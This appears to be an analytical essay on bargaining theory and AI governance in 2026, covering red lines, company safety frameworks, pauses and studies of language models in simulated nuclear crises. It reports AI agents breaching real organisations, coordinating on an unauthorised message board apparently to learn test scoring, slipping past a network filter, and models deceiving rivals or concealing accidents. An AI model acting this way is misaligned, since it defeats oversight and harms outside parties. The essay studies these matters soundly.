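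"Tripwire" is a misleading name for Karnofsky's limits. Schelling's tripwires went off when an enemy touched them, but Karnofsky's require somebody, usually the developer, to run a test, interpret the result and then accept a costly delay. He deliberately set enforcement aside to concentrate on where the tripwires should be, which leaves developers free to pass them in small steps.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

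OpenAI's safety framework ranks dangerous capabilities, with "High" below "Critical". On 5 February 2026 the company treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. In the model's system card, OpenAI described the decision as a precaution.

Precaution is a good answer to capabilities that grow in small steps, because a company that waits for proof that a model has crossed a line lets every ambiguous model through. Under a precautionary rule, the company applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the line. OpenAI has done this in biology. Manheim quotes OpenAI's admission that it lacked "definitive evidence" that its models could help a novice cause severe harm, though it was applying the High safeguards anyway.

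Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher level, Critical. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in a post called *Path to Astra*. Under the framework, a Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

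OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming the rating. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. So the threshold changed what the company released. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, rated the model and decided that its own safeguards were adequate. At launch, it said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. There may be good reasons for this, since people who defend networks need strong tools too. But each new group of trusted users will look much like the previous one, which makes it hard to justify stopping at any particular group.

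### Agents that entered real systems

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 tested the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents that joined the attack seemed to do so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

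On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

The incidents come close to the line on cyberattacks because nobody meant these systems to attack those organisations, but that line covers only attacks that cause serious losses. They are further from the line on self-copying, because a harmful package that spreads is not a copy of the model that wrote it. The Beijing line on deception concerns models that mislead people about their ability to cross the other lines, and METR's findings don't establish that this happened, although the secret message board looks bad.

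The Beijing statement, however, is about what AI systems should be *able* to do, so on that reading a system can cross the line before it causes any losses. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that in a simulation, without being asked, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By that test, AI had probably reached the line before anyone outside the companies was harmed.

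The companies responded by pausing some of their training and testing. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios found that its inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it wasn't a response. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The scientists in Beijing had attached no penalty to their lines, so nobody was bound to do more.

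### Whether the lines failed

Early in 2026, before most of these events, Manheim argued that when AI reaches a supposed red line, people debate definitions and carry on. For example, companies had named chemical weapons as a danger and then concentrated on biological ones. A commenter replied that no chatbot can supply the ingredients, equipment and laboratory skill that a chemical attack requires, and noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had spent $30 million on its plant. Manheim thought the equipment would cost far less. Neither persuaded the other, and their disagreement somewhat supports Manheim's point about definitions, regardless of who was right about the chemistry.

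He also thinks ignored lines do harm. If people get used to seeing lines crossed, they might see even a chemical attack that killed dozens as one more crossing. He would prefer to draw no new lines until governments can enforce them, or at least monitor AI systems and shut them down.

Karl von Wendt, whose earlier essay on red lines Manheim had cited, replied that criminal law is useful even though people still commit murder. He argued that if there is a point beyond which nobody could control an AI, people need to know roughly where it is. He wants rules for developers, such as limits on computing power and required safety tests, to apply well before that point. Manheim agreed that red lines are valuable if they are enforced. Von Wendt is right that a rule can be good even if people sometimes break it. But murderers go to prison often enough to keep the law credible, and AI rules have no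 comparable record of enforcement yet.

On a more favourable reading, some lines worked as designed in 2026. An if-then commitment is meant to let development continue once the safeguards are ready, so a model can reach the threshold without the commitment failing. By that standard, OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence against Manheim's claim that nothing changes when a model reaches a line. The Beijing lines, however, are prohibitions, so they fail once an AI does what they forbid, even if its developer responds promptly.

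The July break-in also weakens the favourable reading. It happened five months after OpenAI began applying its High safeguards and seven weeks before the company called any model Critical. Restrictions on what customers could ask for did not protect against agents in the company's own tests. Karnofsky's framework could cover this, because he lists protection against rogue AI among the safeguards a tripwire might require, but a company would have to apply it as soon as it starts testing a model.

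When capabilities grow in small steps, a developer can easily put off securing its tests. If it waits for a clear danger, it is in the position of Maass's defender, who becomes certain too late. An outside inspector could change this without settling exactly where the line is. If skipping a precaution saves a developer two weeks, the inspector could delay its next release by three, or check one test in five without warning and impose a delay of fifteen weeks for any lapse. Either way, skipping a precaution delays the developer by three weeks on average, which is more than it saves, and enforcement doesn't depend on any single lapse being serious enough to justify a crisis. Every competitor would have to face the same inspector, or the delay would only give another developer the lead.

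## Whether AI companies can bind themselves

Only a government can make every AI company accept the same inspector. Until one does, the companies can only promise to be careful, and each has to guess how much to trust the others.

### Companies and states as bargainers

A company can bind itself more easily than a state in one respect, because courts will enforce its contracts. Schelling counted the ability to be sued among a company's privileges for this reason. An AI company could, for example, deposit $5 billion with a third party and agree to forfeit it if it trained a more powerful model without certain safeguards, much as Schelling's house buyer bound himself with a bet. Rival states have no court that both would obey, so they must rely on devices such as exposed garrisons.

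| | State | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government, which may lose office | A chief executive and board, who depend on investors and on staff whom rivals would gladly hire |
| Who can punish a broken promise | Rival states, allies and voters | Courts and regulators if the promise has legal force, and otherwise customers, staff and investors |
| What it can offer as security | Troops in exposed places, assets held abroad, its reputation | Money, contracts, access for outsiders, its reputation |
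| Who can hold its rivals to the same rule | Nobody | Its government, for the companies within its reach |

Investors mostly make restraint harder, because they lose money when a company delays a product. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Shareholders would struggle to force it to race its competitors, but they can still sell their shares.

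Staff, however, can make a company's promises harder to break. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that some recruits praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. But if Amodei is right, a company that hires people for its promises is like Schelling's union leaders, who stirred up their members and could then no longer back down.

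Law can also make a company's own promises enforceable. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation for not following it. Anthropic satisfies this law with a separate compliance document and keeps its more ambitious plans in a voluntary one. It says it wants to keep the voluntary document focused on the gravest risks, but the threat of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less.

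A government, unlike a treaty partner, can impose the same delay on everyone at once. Suppose a company would lose customers worth 10 if it delayed alone for three months, but only 2 if its rivals delayed too. Suppose it also values the reduction in risk at 1 if it delays alone and at 5 if everyone does. It would then be 9 worse off delaying alone but 3 better off if everyone delayed, so it can consistently refuse to go first and still ask for a law. Such a law would work even if the companies distrusted one another, as long as they trusted the regulator to enforce it.

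### Promises that depend on a capability

In Karnofsky's account, tripwires trigger if-then commitments. He worked through one such commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises that if a model can guide a malicious actor through making a weapon of mass destruction, it will prevent users from getting this help and make it very unlikely that terrorists can steal the model. If the developer cannot do this, it should not release or even store the model. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can accept the same promise, because those who think it is far off expect it to require little of them beyond testing. However, a developer that accepts the promise early may have to act on it when doing so is hardest.

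An if-then commitment is a conditional promise triggered by what the developer's own model can do. In Schelling's bargains, the condition is usually what the other party does. A company that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do neither rewards them for restraint nor punishes them for racing.

By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Anthropic promised to pause as needed. OpenAI said it would not develop a model further if it still rated the risk Critical after adding safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it an alternative to pausing.

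### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic dropped its promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them not to release him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic's board could end the company's commitment at any time by approving a new version of the policy.

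In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. The need to comply had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and it had put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. However, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because passing most quick tests of biological knowledge did not show that a model was dangerous. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be beyond any one company. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

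GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats this argument but acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

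The strength of the argument depends on which game the companies are playing, and Anthropic gave up its promise of restraint before finding out. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals race whatever Anthropic does, so if Anthropic paused alone, it would mostly just lose its position. In a stag hunt, a rival that was sure of Anthropic's restraint would prefer to be careful too, so the promise would have been useful.

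Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. The company's candour has some merit, since a promise it would have abandoned at the critical moment would have protected nobody. But rivals and governments had reason to treat the 2023 pledge as fixed when making their own plans, and they now have less reason to treat any successor that way.

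### Reciprocity or exit

Under Anthropic's new policy, the company's remaining promises depend on what competitors do. Those promises apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to be helping to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
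| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To delay as needed to match or exceed their safeguards |
| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay, though it remains free to |

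Such a release clause can be read as reciprocity, since it makes restraint worthwhile for the rival. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both delay a risky model and 5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. When one company promises to delay whatever happens, its rival can get 12 instead of 10 by rushing. If the company instead promises to delay only if the rival does, the rival gets 10 by delaying and 5 by rushing, so it delays too.

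The same clause can also give the company a way out of its promise. The company would rather have 12 than 10, so it gains by deciding that its rival has been careless. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to delay. Whether the clause works as reciprocity therefore depends largely on who judges the rival's conduct and what happens when the evidence is unclear.

On both points, Anthropic's policy looks more like an exit. Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation applies. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that all its close competitors have strong safeguards. That is not strong evidence, so the policy does not require it to delay. If the policy instead required delay until Anthropic had strong evidence that a competitor was careless, Anthropic would have to delay in the same situation.

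OpenAI's 2025 framework came closer to that second rule. It allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announce it. Outsiders can also see when a system is released, though OpenAI would judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. Google DeepMind said more loosely that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

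Anthropic's policy is also easy to change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. The company doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them in the five months after the February rewrite. Many of these changes were sensible corrections, and some made the policy stricter, such as by letting the Trust demand outside reviews. Still, a rival deciding whether to slow down can rely on the text only for about as long as the board wants to keep it. A rule that amendments take effect only after a year would be a stronger commitment, and it would disadvantage the company only if it wanted to back out.

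### Pauses for one's own safety

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees cannot commit their companies by signing a letter, but if a chief executive publicly endorses their cause, they have a standard to hold the company to. Two months later, Amodei used their phrase in the title of his own appeal.

The first real pauses had a different cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside hacking tests of its models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-use training and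 testing of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards. It did not offer to stay stopped if Anthropic stopped too, or threaten to restart if Anthropic carried on. The pause therefore revealed little about how OpenAI would respond to Anthropic, just as a driver who pulls over because his brakes have failed reveals little about whether he will yield to an oncoming car once they are repaired. A company that offers to pause in exchange for a rival's pause has to say what the rival must do and what will happen if the rival does not do it.

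These pauses bear on Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would set a company back too far. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run, so pausing for a few weeks did not make it lose its place at the frontier, though pausing for six months might.

### Appeals to slow down together

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies then agree on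 common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk thought companies might withhold new abilities from the public but were unlikely to slow their research. His own company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A company can make that kind of pause without a bargain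 with its rivals.

Embedded evaluators could make a bargain possible, although they do not slow anyone down themselves. The company in the example above gains by claiming that its rival has cheated, and outside evaluators at both companies could establish whether it has. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also expects voluntary standards to work better with evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

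By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz argues that neither company was giving them the full access an employee has, because both had trade secrets to protect and found the arrangement expensive and awkward. Partial access may be enough to catch a company skipping its tests, but it probably won't convince a rival that no secret training run exists.

The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were unenthusiastic. Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to back a slowdown, while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the American lead intact and supports restricting China's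 access to advanced chips.

The White House accord of 29 September provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It improves on the earlier pledges by including companies such as Meta that had not volunteered. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signing ceremony put the companies' reputations at stake, as the Formosa Resolution did for the United States. But Trump, who would have to shame any company that broke the accord, had just refused to slow the industry down.

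Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. UA.News reports that he had postponed the main training of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. No incident had caused the delay. More than 100 employees were moving to safety and security teams, joining dozens who had already moved. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

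Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days and needs each one to build the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the 14-day wait would lengthen it by 47%. The rule would therefore cause the largest proportional delay during the runaway improvement that Amodei fears, though the old model can keep working during the wait. The gap between 14 days and 60 is roughly how much more delay he would accept if his competitors had to accept it too.

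Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, but their proposal did not include a delay by OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

### How binding each step was

A step is most useful as a commitment if it requires the company to give something up, is visible to others, and is hard for the company to undo. To win restraint from a rival, the step should usually also depend on what the rival does.

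| Step | Costly | Visible | Conditional on rivals | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Potentially very | Partly, since the thresholds were ambiguous | No, by Anthropic's account | No: the board replaced it |
| Anthropic's 2026 promises | Not until a model is "highly capable" | Partly | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's August pause | Somewhat | Mainly through OpenAI's own reports | No | No: OpenAI meant it to end |
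| Embedded evaluators | Somewhat, in effort and secrecy | Yes | No, though OpenAI matched it | Somewhat: people would notice if they left |
| White House accord | Little | Yes | Only in that all six signed together | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Yes | Announced, but hard to check from outside | No | The lost weeks are gone, but training can restart |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Little at present | Only to insiders and evaluators | No | No |

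Anthropic's policy already had a clause about competitors when Brundage wrote in 2025, so the 2023 promise may have been more conditional by the end than the company suggests.

The six-week delay is the most expensive of these steps that a company is known to have taken without an incident forcing it. But its cost is already sunk, so it is weak evidence of what a company will do next year. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion, so it could afford to wait more easily than a company short of money. The evaluators cost less but may constrain a company more, because expelling them would alarm its staff, its customers and perhaps Congress.

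Every step that significantly delayed a company was one it took regardless of what its rivals did. The only explicit bargain, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, has not yet required it to give anything up. Companies have sometimes stopped for their own reasons, but they have hardly begun to stop in exchange for a rival doing the same.

### A cartel of states and companies

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a way to give companies a lasting reason to keep an agreement. They think ordinary arms control will fail because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors could not check one without exposing the secrets of the other. Their solution is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military and civilian AI distinguishable. Members might put cryptographic marks in military systems, run those systems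 on separate hardware and require them to reach decisions in ways people can follow.

Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products, shut out suppliers that refused, and help with the cost of meeting the rules. Members would also require buyers of their military AI to accept the same standards, much as nuclear suppliers require safeguards from their customers. The benefits of membership are a better incentive than a one-off deposit, because a company that cheats loses income every year.

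However, the cartel would not slow AI down, and its incentives might be too weak if it tried. Suppose a company gains 20 from membership and loses 2 by marking its military systems, so it joins. If membership also required a delay, and the company lost 30 by falling behind its competitors, it would stay out. Each company that stayed out would increase the loss from delay for the rest. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the leaders will reach major milestones at about the same time and that everyone will see breakthroughs coming. Companies and states that believed this would have little reason to race.

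A cartel of companies also faces a legal problem, because American competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict trade. A joint promise to hold back better products could count as restricting output, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, though the society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings.

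Even a public offer to a rival can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told stock analysts that the company would end a price war if its only competitor stopped pursuing Valassis's customers. An AI company's offer to pause if a rival pauses has the same form, although a court might well treat a delay for safety differently from an offer to raise prices. The law thus discourages the kind of conditional promise that Schelling's theory recommends, while leaving companies free to pause alone.

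Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government could pass a law that binds all the companies, and they may lobby for it together. The Defense Production Act already gives government-sponsored voluntary agreements some protection from competition law. Competition law is therefore a strong objection to a private pact but a weak one to Vaynman and Volpe's proposal, which includes the states that write the law.

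Vaynman and Volpe recognise that the leading companies could use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Even if the government granted an exemption from competition law, a regulator would still have to make sure that the companies agreed on safeguards and delays, not on prices or customers. An American exemption also could not make a Chinese company keep the agreement. For that, the companies' governments would have to reach a bargain first.

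## Whether AI models bargain as Schelling's theory expects

Officials who negotiate such a bargain may ask AI models for advice or let them do some of the negotiating. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how language models make threats, keep promises and look for focal points.

### A nuclear crisis played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through a simulated crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

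The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear weapons and a cautious president who worried about his image. Beta had the larger army and a premier profiled as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. The models moved at the same time each turn. Each assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced a public signal and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal.

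The models picked their actions from 30 descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a score that the models could not see. Military exercises scored 40, a full-scale conventional assault 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The eight concessions had scores below zero. The side with the higher score gained territory, which stood for any strategic advantage, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

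| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that roughly matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Turns in which the model described unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Most extreme deliberate choice | Threat to destroy cities | Final warning before a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |

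Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at scores below 200, when little was at stake. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time at scores between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Its rivals could see its recent record but failed to adjust.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 promised restraint and usually showed it. Its rivals rated it highly credible and took its territory. With a deadline, its average action score rose from 78 to 200. On the last turn of one game, when it was about to lose a contest for mineral rights, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

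Gemini used nuclear weapons in some games and won others with conventional forces alone. It wrote: "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Schelling's stranger with the bloodshot eyes also gains from looking irrational. But Gemini won only four of its 12 games against other models.

In Schelling's game between North and East, a threat worked only alongside a promise, which helps to explain these records. GPT-5.2 reassured its rivals but didn't threaten them, so they could safely attack. Claude and Gemini made frightening threats, but their rivals had little reason to expect that yielding would make them safe.

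### Whether the threats worked

Threats rarely made the opponent back down. Payne examined 268 actions at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". The opponent chose a milder action on the next turn only 25% of the time. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave 25% as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but the figure also covers threats and posturing. For actions scoring 450 or more, the rate is 18% in the paper's main text but 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix table.

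The models also issued 285 explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). After 27% of them, the opponent took a milder action. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably. Their threats succeeded at almost the same rate, 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude. If credibility mattered as much as Schelling thought, Claude's threats should have worked noticeably better.

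Payne does not report how often opponents chose milder actions after ordinary moves, which makes these rates hard to interpret. The threats helped if that baseline was 10%, but backfired if it was 40%. The count also misses successful deterrence, because a model that was deterred from attacking leaves no failed threat to record.

In about 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Models that were losing sometimes reduced their violence.

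### How the rules shaped the results

Payne's game tests reputation more than commitment. A model could announce what it would do, but it could not commit itself by removing or penalising its own options. Its announcements may also have come too late to affect the other side's move that turn. One appendix describes signals as the only communication within a turn, but according to another, neither side saw the other's signal until the following turn. If so, the players resembled Schelling's bargainers by post, whose letters arrive after the other side has acted. A signal could still build a reputation, and a conditional threat could apply to later turns.

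The rules also gave the models little reason to concede. A player that chose a milder action than its rival lost territory, and it could not make a deal that secured anything in return. One side's gain was always the other's loss, whereas Schelling wrote about rivals with something to gain together. The players' main common interest was avoiding nuclear war, and all-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The absence of concessions would be more alarming in a game where a compromise could benefit both sides.

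Some of the models' apparent strategy came from the text they were given. Gemini called its style "intuitive with bravado", a phrase copied from the Beta premier's profile. Payne quotes a line about the value of an unpredictable reputation as an example of Gemini's thinking, but the footnote attributes it to Claude playing Beta. The profile doesn't fully explain such statements, since GPT-5.2 also played Beta and never described unpredictability as a strategy. Payne also writes that the models raised credibility and reputation spontaneously, although their instructions told them to assess each turn whether the opponent had kept its word. The models were probably also trained on a good deal of writing about Cold War strategy, so writing like Schelling is weak evidence that they bargain as he predicted.

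The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without. In one scenario with a deadline, the model read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, it read that defeat would destroy its government, and that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

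GPT-5.2's reversal is still striking: it lost all three games against Claude without deadlines and won all three with deadlines. If its six wins against other models had been spread at random among its 12 games, all six would have come in deadline games only about 3% of the time. Something in those scenarios probably changed its behaviour, though it may not have been the deadline.

The finding that Claude's small signals were reliable and its large ones were not is less certain. Payne counts a signal as matched if the action falls within 50 points of it. A model could therefore announce exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as truthful, while one that announced a nuclear threat (350) and made a limited strike (450) would not. This fixed margin makes any model look more reliable at low levels. It does not explain why Claude's large deviations nearly always went upward,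 so part of the pattern may be real.

Payne also claims that rivals who believed each other's threats escalated faster. His evidence is one game per model against its own copy, and the games used different scenarios. The two Claudes, both highly credible, fought to a finish in seven turns. The two GPT-5.2s were just as credible, yet their game ran for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The two Geminis, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. These results fit a weaker claim, that the effect of credibility depends on what a player credibly signals it will do.

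### Accidents that only went upward

Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side whose action escalated learned that this was unintended. Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games.

Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. The main text explains this clearly, but several footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. In the game with limited strikes, GPT-5.2 had announced the same strikes that it chose, so the attack differed from its announcement only because of the accident. The paper nevertheless presents that attack as a surprise that exploited a reputation for bluffing.

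An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the games never made an action milder and that the paper's charts count actions escalated by accident as the models' own behaviour. It also criticises news coverage of the finding that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. That figure counts every action scoring 450 or more, which includes threats against cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower. These objections weaken the claim that GPT-5.2 was willing to start an all-out war, but cast less doubt on the finding that it deliberately chose several nuclear strikes.

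No model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions invited it to consider doing so. Some models reasoned that the misunderstanding might help them, and their rivals treated accidents as deliberate. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on such uncertainty, which can also lead to accidental war. A government that used a model in a crisis would need to decide in advance who reports accidents, because the model might keep quiet about them to gain an advantage.

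### Larger tests with simpler choices

Earlier experiments also found that models escalate. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated conflicts among invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, and that most took violent or nuclear actions, though rarely. The same paper describes similar results by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts play through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules.

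Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament yet. The closest large comparison is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, varied the country and wording, and put each version to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

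Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers. GPT-5.2 is the only model in both studies. When researchers told it that its country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic strike, its rate of nuclear answers rose by 4.2 percentage points. In Payne's study, it reached the nuclear-strike level in 17% of its games without a deadline and 100% of those with one. A frightening description may therefore matter less than playing many turns against a rival who is winning. But the benchmark cannot test this directly, because no opponent responds to the model's choice.

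The benchmark's most useful result is that models often answered the same question inconsistently. All five runs of an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and on 24% of the questions the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Answers also varied by country, with models recommending nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may reflect real military doctrines.

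*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only one country had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore not predict what it would do if it thought the question was real.

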